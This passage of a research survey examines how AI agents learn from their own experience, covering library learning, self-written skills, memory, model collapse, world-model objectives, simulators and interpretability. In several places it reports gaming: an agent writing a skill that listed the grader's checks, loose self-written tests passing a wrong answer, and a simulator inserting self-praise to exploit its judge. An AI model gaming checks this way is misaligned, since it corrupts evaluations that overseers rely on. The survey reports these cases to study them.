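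Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, searched LEGO-Prover's published logs for signs of reuse. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them were among the lemmas it received in its final, successful attempts. Only one lemma appeared verbatim in two different solutions. Six appeared in two solutions if matching names were enough to count, and none appeared in three.

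The same study examined TroVE, which stores Python functions for solving mathematical word problems. TroVE samples 15 programs per problem and takes a majority vote on the answer. It generates five without using the library, five while trying to create a new function, and five while trying to reuse an existing one. After 3,201 questions, the libraries contained 15 functions. Two of them had helped produce later correct answers, a test for perfect squares once and a test for prime numbers twice.

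The researchers tested whether the library helped in some less visible way by switching off its use in TroVE while keeping the 15 attempts. Accuracy rose from 25.8% to 29.0% in number theory, also rose in counting and intermediate algebra, and fell slightly in geometry. For LEGO-Prover, they gave each problem its own library so that nothing could pass between problems, and LEGO-Prover solved one fewer problem. That test covered only 12 problems, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

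A lemma might still help as an example to imitate. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025), the same researchers ran LEGO-Prover again with three newer language models and measured how much of each lemma's text appeared, in the same order, in the finished proof. Retrieved lemmas resembled the proofs more closely than other lemmas from the same library, so the models were using them. When the researchers counted only lemmas that resembled at least two proofs, this difference disappeared. LEGO-Prover was writing lemmas for one problem at a time and using them on that problem.

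### Comparisons at equal cost

If the libraries went unused, something else must have raised the scores. A LEGO-Prover attempt uses about six times as much computation as an attempt by the simpler method, and 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, because it also writes and adapts lemmas. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore compared the two methods twice, first with the same number of attempts and then with the same amount of computation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

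| Language model and share of the test set | Simpler method | LEGO-Prover, same attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, all problems | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o, 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o, 10% | 25.0 | 29.2 | 22.2 |
| o3-mini, 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

With the two stronger models, LEGO-Prover is ahead until the simpler method gets an equal budget. Because a library might need many attempts before it becomes useful, the researchers also ran the simpler method for longer, up to roughly LEGO-Prover's full budget. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the simpler method matched or beat LEGO-Prover throughout. The researchers could not afford to run it that far with o3-mini.

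Extra attempts at each problem similarly explain TroVE's advantage. Its developers reported 20% accuracy, against 12% for a baseline that writes programs without a library. In *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TROVE on MATH*, Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) gave the baseline the same 15 attempts per problem as TroVE, and its accuracy rose to 24%.

They also found a mistake in TroVE's code that had lowered its accuracy. The code took a majority vote within each group of five programs and then another among the three winners. Suppose the right answer appears twice in every group, while each group also produces its own wrong answer three times. The right answer is eliminated in the first round, even though it has six of the 15 votes and each wrong answer has only three. Counting all 15 votes together raised TroVE's accuracy from 22% to 25%, one point above the baseline, but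 that lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

These audits show that a higher score is poor evidence of reuse, because the extra attempts and computation that come with a library can raise the score without any reuse. They do not prove that language models cannot learn a useful library, because the problems may offer little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked through TroVE's questions and suspected that they were too varied, and that Python's standard tools already covered most of what the questions had in common.

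### DreamProver's lemmas

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this challenge with a theorem prover modelled on DreamCoder. In its wake stage, a language model tries to prove up to 100 training problems, breaking hard ones into smaller theorems. In its sleep stage, the prover groups similar theorems and proposes a general lemma for each group. It then removes near-duplicates and keeps only the lemmas it can prove in Lean, a proof checker like Isabelle. When the library is full, it drops the least-used lemmas. After five cycles, the library contains fewer than 100 lemmas, so the model can read them all before each new proof.

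Zhang and colleagues counted how often these lemmas appeared in proofs of new theorems.

| Subject | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Theorems proved | Proofs using a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 104 | 71 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 37 | 29 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 26 | 18 |

About 71% of the proofs contained a learned lemma, a very different result from LEGO-Prover's. But "reuse" has a weaker meaning here. Zhang and colleagues count a lemma as reused if it appears in at least one proof of a test theorem, because it came from the training problems. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues required it to appear in two solutions. In number theory, the used lemmas averaged 1.3 uses each, so at least 21 of the 29 appeared only once in the test proofs. In combinatorics, the same was true of at least 15 of the 19. The prover returned regularly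 to learned lemmas only in inequalities, where the used lemmas averaged 2.7 uses each.

Many of the lemmas are also famous results, such as Fermat's little theorem and Nesbitt's inequality, that appear in any large language model's training data, so DreamProver did not need to discover them. Its library gives the model a short list of relevant, precisely stated results that it can cite without proving them again.

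A lemma can also appear in a proof that would have succeeded without it, so removing the library is a better test of its value. Zhang and colleagues did this on 154 inequality problems.

| Version of DreamProver | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One pass instead of repeated cycles | 76 |
| One pass, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| One pass, retrieving lemmas as LEGO-Prover does | 61 |
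| No library | 55 |

A library the model wrote in one pass, without grouping, was no better than having no library. The benefit came from combining similar results, testing them on further problems and discarding those that went unused.

DreamProver also proved more theorems than Hilbert, a system that breaks problems into parts but keeps nothing between them. It used 48% fewer output tokens (the units of text a model produces) per test problem, not counting those used to build the library. If each library took 100 training problems to build, and those tokens are spread over the test problems, DreamProver used slightly fewer tokens than Hilbert in inequalities and number theory, and about 40% more in combinatorics, which had only 43 test problems. Extra computation therefore seems unlikely to explain all of the advantage. But Zhang and colleagues did not report how well DreamProver would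 do without a library if it could use those extra tokens on the test problems, so the question of extra computation, which undermined the earlier systems' results, remains partly open.

### Skills written as instructions

A proof checker guarantees that every stored lemma is true, but most other work offers no such guarantee. Many agents now use skills, which are folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts, for jobs such as analysing a company's filings or repairing a website. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills on 87 tasks whose results could be checked automatically. Skills that people had selected and edited raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of a language model and the software that runs it.

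On three combinations, they also had the agent write its own skills. The agent read the task and wrote the skills without solving it, then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
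| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Self-written skills lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated ones raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. Some runs with self-written skills produced no score, but these made up at most 3% of the total, too few to explain the losses.

The figures for curated skills are probably optimistic, because Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of much higher quality than those people usually share online. More instruction did not always help. Tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 or 19 points, compared with 10 for tasks with four or more. On a few tasks, agents given a curated skill abandoned a simpler method that had been working.

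Li and colleagues read a few records to find out what went wrong with the self-written skills, choosing cases with extreme gaps between conditions. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a three-dimensional scan. Its own skill included a critical warning that the scan used millimetres and a script that converted the units. In both later attempts, the agent ran the script without questioning it, and the result was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill included a warning against making this assumption. Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the check to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption was less unreasonable than it first seemed. The case is a small example of entrenchment, because the agent's guess in one session was passed to the next as an established fact.

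Other failures had causes other than bad advice. Claude Code sometimes used up its run writing the skill and never produced an answer. For the other two agents, 10 of the 12 records examined contained no sign that the agent had opened the skills. Li and colleagues list this among the causes of the deficit, but unopened skills should leave the success rate unchanged, and it was 11 points lower. The size of the loss for those two agents therefore remains largely unexplained.

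One of the clearest successes was also weak evidence of learning. The agent wrote its skill while it had access to the environment in which the benchmark would later grade it. The skill listed the items that the automatic check would look for, so it worked as an answer key for that one task.

An earlier version of *SkillsBench* reported that self-written skills brought no benefit on average, rather than a loss of 8 to 11 points. In both versions, they were no substitute for curated skills. How much harm they do probably depends on the procedure, such as whether the agent has to write the skills and solve the task in the same run. These results are compatible with reports of gains from self-written skills that an agent has refined, because *SkillsBench* tests first drafts written before the agent has solved anything. Refinement also mattered for DreamProver. The full system proved 49 more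 problems than it did without a library, and repeated cycles of use, checking and pruning accounted for 28 of them.

### Agents that follow their own past

Instead of writing skills, an agent can also store records of its past attempts, called *trajectories*, and consult them when a similar task comes up. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely a language-model agent's output resembles the stored output. They call this *experience-following*. It is useful when the old attempt was right, but if the attempt was wrong, the agent may repeat the error and store the new result, which can mislead the next attempt. They also found that some records that looked correct made poor examples for later tasks.

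A simple calculation shows how much depends on the strength of this tendency. Suppose an agent consults one record per task and stores every attempt. It errs 10% of the time after reading a correct record and 60% of the time after reading a wrong one. In the long run, the share of errors e satisfies

e = 0.6e + 0.1(1 − e)

so e = 20%, twice the rate the agent would have with a clean memory. If it errs 95% of the time after reading a wrong record, the share of errors climbs to 67%. The agent is just as competent as before when its memory is right. It only follows its past more faithfully.

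Checking records before storing them breaks the loop. In the first case, a check that removes 80% of the wrong records would lower the error rate from 20% to about 11%. Xiong and colleagues suggest a check that takes little extra work, judging a stored record by how well the agent does on later tasks when it retrieves that record.

An agent can also derive general rules from its trajectories and store them. Deriving a rule may help with the current task, but relying on the stored rule later could do harm. An agent can return to the details in a trajectory and draw a different lesson from them, whereas a stored rule omits those details and doesn't indicate which of them mattered.

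An association between errors in memory and later errors is weak evidence that agents reproduce their mistakes, because the two can occur together even if memory has no influence. Suppose half of all tasks are of a hard type, on which an agent fails 50% of the time, and half are of an easy type, on which it fails 5% of the time. An agent that does not use its memory will fail 46% of the time on tasks of a type where its stored attempt failed, and 21% of the time where the stored attempt succeeded, because failures are concentrated in the hard type. To establish that the record caused the error, researchers would need to change the record and keep the task the same. Randomly choosing which agents keep their stored rules would also avoid this weakness.

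### Training on self-generated data

An agent can delete a bad record that it consults, but errors are harder to remove once engineers have trained a model on its own output, because they are then in the weights. Such training includes practice inside a learned simulator and training a language model on text or solutions written by its predecessor.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) showed that models degrade when each is trained on data generated by the one before, and that rare kinds of data disappear first. Random sampling is enough to cause this effect, known as *model collapse*, even without bias or bad judgement. Suppose 1% of the boxes in a storeroom are fragile. A model learns this frequency from 100 real boxes and generates 100 imaginary ones, the next model learns from those, and so on. The chance that the first 100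 boxes include no fragile ones is 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). A model that has seen no fragile boxes will generate none, so no later model can learn that they exist.

The loss continues even if the first sample is perfect. The variety in a model can be measured as p(1 − p), where p is the frequency of fragile boxes, and it is zero when all boxes are alike. If each sample contains n boxes, this variety is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n in each generation, so larger samples delay the collapse but do not prevent it. With n = 100, about 37% of the variety remains after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500.

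Keeping the real data does. If each model learns from the 100 original boxes together with 100 generated ones, the original boxes pull the estimate back every time. The variance of p around its value in the real sample then settles at

p(1 − p) / (3n + 1)

which is about a third of the uncertainty that came from looking at only 100 boxes in the first place. It never grows beyond that. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found the same contrast in trained networks. Models degraded when generated data replaced the real data, but not when it accumulated alongside them.

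Retaining the original data stops a model from drifting but cannot give it information the data lacked. If the original 100 boxes included no fragile ones, keeping them will not help the model learn about fragile boxes. An outside check can do more because it adds information the model did not have. For example, if a model writes correct proofs in 10% of its attempts, engineers can use Lean to check every proof and train only on those that pass, so all the training data are correct.

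Imperfect checks become much less useful as the model gets weaker. If a check accepts all correct solutions but also 5% of wrong ones, 69% of the accepted solutions are correct for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, the figure is 17%. Even with a perfect check, problems that the model never solves are missing from its training data, because the check can accept only solutions the model produces.

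DreamCoder's dreaming phase has two protections. Half of the network's training examples come from real tasks, and DreamCoder runs each program to find out what it does before the network learns from it. An agent that writes its own checks has less protection. In a *SkillsBench* task on measuring vital signs by radar, the agent wrote a skill that included a test for implausible results, but the limits were so loose that the script's own implausible answer passed.

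## Comparisons of training objectives

What a network learns from its data depends on its *training objective*, the number that training lowers (a loss) or raises (a reward). Training does not push a network to encode information that has no effect on this number. Two networks trained on the same data with different objectives can therefore learn very different models of the world.

### What each objective rewards

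In the table, p is the probability that the network gives to what actually came next.

| Objective | In one line |
|---|---|
| Predict the next token | loss = −log p(next token, given all earlier tokens) |
| Predict the next image | loss = sum over pixels of (predicted − real)² |
| Predict a representation of the next state | loss = distance(predicted code, code of the real next state) |
| Predict the result of one's own action | loss = −log p(observation, given the history and the action) |
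| Succeed at the task | loss = −(average reward), where success earns 1 and failure 0 |

Token and pixel prediction objectives score every token or pixel, whether or not it matters for what the agent should do. Suppose an agent tests a program and the terminal prints 400 tokens, one of which shows whether the program passed. If a model assigns a probability of only 10% to the correct verdict and 97% to each of the other 399 tokens, the verdict accounts for about 16% of the loss, although it may be all the agent needs. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulated online shop, where a predicted page can reproduce nearly everything but omit the product the agent wants. It proposes training the simulator so that the agent makes the same decision on the predicted page as on the real one.

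Training an agent to predict the results of its actions uses the same loss formula as token prediction, but applies it only to what the environment returns. The network then has to learn what actions do, though only for the actions in its data.

Training on task success does not reward prediction, so a network can ignore any fact about its environment that does not change which actions succeed. Success can also be too rare to learn from. If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts and the learning algorithm compares eight attempts at each task, all eight fail 92% of the time, and the agent learns nothing from them.

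### Predicting codes instead of pixels

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, is the design that LeCun proposed in 2022 as an alternative to predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model that compares actions by predicting codes of future images, belongs to this family. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets out the calculation. An encoder f turns the present observation x and the later observation y into codes, and a predictor g estimates the second code from the first and some further information c, which for an agent is its action:

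loss = distance( g(f(x), c), f(y) )

In a JEPA, the prediction target is itself an output of the encoder, so training can lower the loss by dropping information that is hard to predict. If a lamp in the storeroom flickers at random, every flicker adds to a pixel predictor's loss, while a JEPA encoder can leave the lamp out of its representation.

The encoder can also discard everything by giving every image the same code, which makes the prediction always right and the loss zero. *Delta-JEPA* (2026) calls preventing this *collapse* a central design problem. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) describes two common remedies. DINO-WM takes its encoder from a network already trained for other purposes. *LeWorldModel* (2026) learns the encoder and predictor together from pixels, with an added penalty that keeps the codes spread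 out. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) mentions a third remedy, in which a slowly changing copy of the encoder supplies the targets.

A code that varies from image to image may still be useless. Suppose the storeroom walls have a different colour in each recording, and the colour never changes during a recording. An encoder that registers only the colour produces varied codes and perfect predictions, but a planner could not use those codes to find a box. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this kind of failure "physical representation laziness". Its remedy, training the encoder on physical quantities as well, improved both prediction and planning, especially when data were scarce. However, someone has to know which quantities matter, as with the extra information that restores identifiability.

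A planner typically encodes an image of the goal and looks for actions whose predicted result has a code close to the goal's. Hu and colleagues point out that this distance may not reflect how close the agent is to finishing the task. For example, two images may have similar codes even though an object faces the wrong way in one of them. Their method, SCALE, rearranges the codes, and planning with it was more successful than with LeWorldModel in both manipulation and navigation.

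*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) provides the cleanest comparison between predicting codes and predicting observations. An agent had to move a point across a plane to a goal. Two models used the same predictive network and looked three steps ahead, but one predicted the future code and the other the future observation. The performance of the model that predicted codes declined less as the researchers added unpredictable noise to the observations and as the goal required more planning decisions. The gap was widest at 25 decisions, where the success rate of the model that predicted observations fell sharply.

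Since only the target differed, neither extra data nor a larger network can explain the result. But the noise was irrelevant by design, so dropping unpredictable detail did no harm. In a real scene, a hard-to-predict detail may matter. *QQWorld* (2026) describes the general trade-off in predicting pixels, which gives a network a rich training signal but also makes it model irrelevant detail and increases the compute needed for rollouts.

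Evidence from larger systems also favours predicting codes, though the comparisons are less controlled. *VJEPA* (2026) summarises work by Terver and colleagues in which planning without reconstructing images matched or beat reconstruction-based models, particularly when rewards were rare or missing. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes a probing study which found that prediction, rather than reconstruction, makes the latent states of video models informative about actions. Reconstruction can work too, as in Dreamer 4, whose tokenizer learned by rebuilding images.

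### Training a network to keep a belief

A transformer can attend to its whole history at every step, so next-token training does not force it to keep a summary of the current state in one place. This may partly explain why networks that predicted taxi routes almost perfectly still failed Vafa and colleagues' tests of coherence.

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds an objective in which the network also predicts its own next hidden state. If each hidden state, together with the next token, is enough to work out the following one, and each also predicts its next token correctly, then a single state contains everything needed to predict the rest of the sequence. The paper calls this a *belief state* and defines it by the condition

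E[f(future) | hidden state] = E[f(future) | whole history]

for every (bounded) quantity f that depends on the future tokens. A complete copy of the history would also meet this condition. The definition therefore rules out missing information but does not require two histories that lead to the same street corner to have the same code. Any compression has to come from the network's limited size or from the way training works.

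### Rewarding a language agent for its predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains language models to predict the meaning of an observation rather than its exact words. The method, RWML, begins by letting the model act in an environment and recording each history, action and resulting observation. The model then receives a recorded history and action, reasons about what will happen, and writes down the observation it expects. It earns

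reward = 1 if 1 − cos(E(predicted text), E(real text)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

where E is a separate network that turns a text into a list of numbers, cos measures how closely two such lists point in the same direction, and τ sets how strict the test is. The learning algorithm compares several predictions for each example, much as WoVR's compares rollouts, and never needs to know whether the original attempt at the task succeeded.

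The researchers tested RWML on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and τ² Bench, where the agent handles customer-service cases by talking to a simulated user and calling software tools. For tool replies in τ² Bench, they rewarded overlapping word sequences instead, because E's output hardly changes when structured data is missing a field. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

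| Training | ALFWorld | τ² Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| RWML's data, but reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| RWML's data, but next-token loss | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task rewards | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Next-token loss, then task rewards | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task rewards | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML alone raised success by 19.6 points on ALFWorld and 6.9 on τ² Bench. The format-only control used the same data and training budget but gained almost nothing, so the gains from RWML cannot be explained by more exposure to the environment or better formatting.

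The comparison with next-token loss is less controlled because the methods differed in more than their objectives. The next-token model predicted observations without reasoning first and learned from one correct answer per example, while RWML generated 8 or 16 reasoned attempts and so used more computation. Next-token training lowered the ALFWorld model's score on a test of general knowledge by 10.1 points, compared with 2.4 for RWML.

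RWML improved the predictions. Two people judged 400 of them without knowing which came from the trained models, and accepted a prediction only if it included everything critical to the task. The share they accepted rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ² Bench. Measured by the reward itself, accuracy after training was higher, at 76% and 74%. In one ALFWorld example, the agent had to fetch a knife, and the trained model predicted a knife, a fork, a spoon, a bowl and a bottle on a countertop. The real countertop had two butter knives but no knife. That difference matters in this game, but a measure of overall similarity could easily miss it.

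Replacing the similarity measure with a larger language model as judge lowered success on ALFWorld to 14.5% when the judge answered yes or no, and to 3.6% when it gave graded scores. This was partly because the judge sometimes rewarded predictions that showed no understanding of the task.

Agents trained with RWML and then task rewards beat those trained on task rewards alone by 6.9 points on ALFWorld and 5.7 on τ² Bench. Extra training may explain this advantage, because the task-reward stage was the same length in every run and RWML added to it, by about 250,000 predictions on ALFWorld. The additional data alone are not enough to explain the gains, since a model first trained on the same data with next-token loss ended up 0.6 points below task rewards alone on ALFWorld and 2.3 above on τ² Bench. But no run used a longer task-reward stage or put the format-only stage before it, and either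 test would show how much of the advantage came from the additional computation.

In a second τ² Bench evaluation, with a different simulated user and a higher step limit, RWML alone reached 45.3%, task rewards alone reached 38.0%, and RWML with task rewards added reached 46.0%. These agents therefore seem to have learned customer service mostly from prediction, whereas on ALFWorld task rewards contributed far more. The benefit of RWML also depends on the model. On τ² Bench, the weaker model from the ALFWorld tests struggled to use what it had learned about the environment to make better decisions.

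### Predicting while learning to act

Engineers can also combine the two objectives in a single stage. *ECHO* (2026) trains agents that work in a computer terminal with

loss = task-reward loss + λ × (−log p of the terminal's output)

where λ is the weight on prediction. At λ = 0.1, the agent's performance stopped improving or got worse. At 0.2, some agents collapsed into issuing commands whose output was easy to predict but useless. An agent that chooses its own actions can lower its prediction loss by making its world duller. RWML avoids this problem because the actions come from earlier recordings and the model only predicts their results.

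Training an agent only on its actions can also make it worse at predicting its environment. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compares two ways of training an agent to imitate recorded terminal sessions before reinforcement learning. One method includes only the commands in its loss, and the other also includes the terminal's output. On 300 held-out sessions, the agent trained only on commands predicted most of the output worse than the original model did, while the other agent predicted the output better than the original model. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained on both also kept more variety in the later parts of its commands, which gives an agent more alternatives to explore.

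*Antares* (2026) trains models to locate security flaws in code. Much terminal output consists of file names and code found in only one project, so the models learn to predict a representation of the output instead of its exact tokens, as JEPA models do with images.

### Language models as simulators

An agent's world model can also be a separate language model that simulates the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in five text environments: household chores (ALFWorld), school science (SciWorld), adventure games (TextWorld), an online shop (WebShop) and calls to software tools (StableToolBench). They compared models given only a prompt with small models fine-tuned on at least 40,000 recorded interactions per environment.

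The first two columns of figures give the percentage of next states that a model predicted word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw three examples in its prompt, and the fine-tuned model was Qwen2.5-7B. The last column gives the fine-tuned model's *consistency ratio*. To calculate it, the researchers let an agent act inside the model, repeated its actions in the real environment, and divided the resulting success rate by the agent's usual success rate.

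| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned model | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0 | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 73.1 | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 49.1 | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 56.7 | 79.1 | 0.67 |
| StableToolBench | 0.0 | 48.9 | (single step) |

Exact matching can mark correct predictions as wrong when many wordings describe the same state. In TextWorld, consistency was high although nearly three in ten predictions failed to match, and in StableToolBench the fine-tuned model scored 79% on a measure of shared words. In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model received a full description of the starting state, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Its near-perfect scores there show that it had learned how states change, but not that it could infer what was hidden.

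Without such help, GPT-4o completed only 16.5% of its shopping tasks when it chose its actions inside the model and the researchers repeated them in the real shop, compared with 29.4% when it acted in the real shop directly, a ratio of 0.56. When the researchers started the rollouts from real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1. No model can infer from a search query which products a shop stocks. The real results supplied those facts, so the model had to predict only what followed from them.

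Li and colleagues also tested whether the variety of the training data matters when the amount stays the same. They trained one SciWorld model on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o and another on 1,000 recordings from each of four agents. For GPT-4o-mini, which was not among the four, the consistency ratio was 0.49 with the first model and 0.81 with the second. Judging from the percentages, there were about 195 tasks, so the ratios reflect roughly 12 and 20 successes. The difference is in the same direction as in the Manhattan and Othello results.

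In another test, agents used the model to predict whether a purchase would succeed before making it, and kept shopping if the model predicted failure. With up to two checks, all seven agents improved, by 1 to 16 points. Part of this gain may come from the extra shopping, since Li and colleagues did not compare the checks with simply making agents delay a purchase.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

Other groups have since trained simulators on far more data. *WebWorld* learned from over a million interactions with the open web. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two simulators trained on more than 10 million interaction records from seven domains, including terminals, web search and phone apps.

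The team trained the simulator in three stages. In the first, it learned to predict observations token by token, with a loss that mostly skipped replies that only repeat the action. The second stage used 7,094 examples to teach it to reason before predicting. The third used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a judge, another language model that scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Some examples also had an automatic check, and for these the team weighted the judge's score and the check 9 to 1. The simulator learned to exploit the judge by inserting praise for its own output into its predictions. The team countered this by using the automatic checks and by telling the judge to accept only exact matches for content that the environment fully determines.

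The three stages raised the larger model's score on the team's own benchmark from 54.7 to 58.7 out of 100, just above GPT-5.4's 58.3. The benchmark uses the same five criteria as the training reward, which may account for part of the gain. In a separate experiment, the team applied the third stage to terminal data alone, and scores rose in three other domains within ten training steps. They take this as a sign that the model gained general knowledge about environments, but it could also have improved this quickly by learning what kind of answer the judge scores highly.

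The team then trained agents inside the simulator. Training on simulated office and coding tasks raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one real benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. Both agents practised in simulation, so the quality of the simulator evidently mattered.

Simulation without detailed instructions was much less useful for agents that use software tools. Their success rate on the Tool Decathlon benchmark fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. It rose to 36.1% when the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and directions for each task, such as which errors to introduce. The team derived both from real sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro succeeded. The gain therefore depended on real data and the work of other models, much as the simulated shop depended on real search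 results.

To compare simulated with real-environment training on web search, the team created 1,000 fictional worlds, including one with a smartphone market in 2029, and trained an agent with the simulator acting as the search engine. In the first 60 training steps, this agent reached 50.3 on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the real web, while an agent trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

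The two agents' training differed in more than whether the search engine was real. The simulator had instructions to keep complete answers out of its search snippets, so its agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. With the live engine, snippets often sufficed, and the figure fell to 1.5. The agent trained on fictional worlds also could not answer from memory. A live engine with shortened snippets would have been a closer comparison. The result supports the design of the exercises more than the simulator's accuracy, since there were no real facts about these worlds for it to reproduce.

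Finally, the team used world-model training as preliminary training for an agent. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning only to predict single observations, then tested it on agent tasks without further training. Its scores rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 64.5% to 67.9% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, and from 62.3% to 71.3% on a function-calling test, which its world-model training had not covered.

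These gains are broader than RWML's, but the experiment lacks RWML's format-only control. Predicting an observation from a long history also exercises reasoning, instruction following and the handling of long texts, as *Qwen-AgentWorld* acknowledges, and any of these could help an agent. The evidence for better foresight comes from the agent's written reasoning. When the agent stated what it expected to happen next, it was right 78.3% of the time after the warm-up and 69.9% before. These figures cover only the turns in which the agent made a prediction, and the predictions before and after the warm-up may have differed in difficulty.

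## Observations of large language models

Researchers could check each of Qwen-AgentWorld's written predictions against what its environment returned next. Most of what a large language model learns cannot be checked this way, because nobody has a complete description of the world its training text covers.

Researchers can test some of what a language model has learned without a complete answer key. For example, if a model is asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has, they can test whether it represents "spider" before answering, and whether changing that representation changes the answer. They can also compare how separately trained models organise the same items, and check how often answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

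### Reading words a model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked inside Anthropic's Claude models for concepts that a model could put into words but had not. At every token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that each layer updates, and the final version determines the next token. The researchers calculated how a small change to this list at an earlier layer would affect the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. Averaging the effect over 1,000 texts gave them one table of numbers, J, for each layer. For the activations h at that layer, their *Jacobian lens* computes

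scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

where W is the model's own table for converting its final layer into tokens, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns them into positive scores that add up to 1. The top of the list consists of words that these activations generally make the model more likely to write, now or later.

The averaging separates a general readiness to use a word from the quirks of a single text. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't need a list of concepts chosen in advance. But it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers the researchers can't make sense of some of the top words.

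When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and wrote only the answer, 49, the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 highest at successively later layers.

Each token has its own direction in the activations, called a lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the *J-space* as all the sums of a small number of lens vectors, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

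### Swapping a concept or a plan

To test whether the model uses these concepts, the researchers swapped one for another and left the rest of the activations unchanged. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps changed the answer to match the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

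Swapping the concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer ("eight"), which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has the answer. If the vector for "spider" already contained a little of "eight", and swapping it only inserted a new answer, both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether a representation found without the lens would work as well. They averaged the activations from several prompts that implied the same hidden concept, then split the average into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside the J-space typically accounted for only 10–15% of the variation.

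| What they swapped | Answer changed as expected (90 questions) |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 6% |

Most of the representation therefore had little effect on the answer except through the J-space. A probe trained on all the activations could easily have read the concept from the part that least affected the answer.

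A concept is more useful if many calculations can draw on it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes how swapping "France" for "China" inside the model changed its answers for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. The full experiment covered 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Swaps mostly failed when the lens had barely shown the original concept, as with number words. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong vectors for them.

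Researchers could read a future position from the memory of the agents in ForageWorld, but nobody changed it to see whether the agent went somewhere else. Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with rhymes. They gave Sonnet 4.5 the first line of a couplet, ending in "night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "the coming fight". When they replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it. This is good evidence of planning, though only a few words ahead, and it does not show that the model can predict the effects of an action in the outside world.

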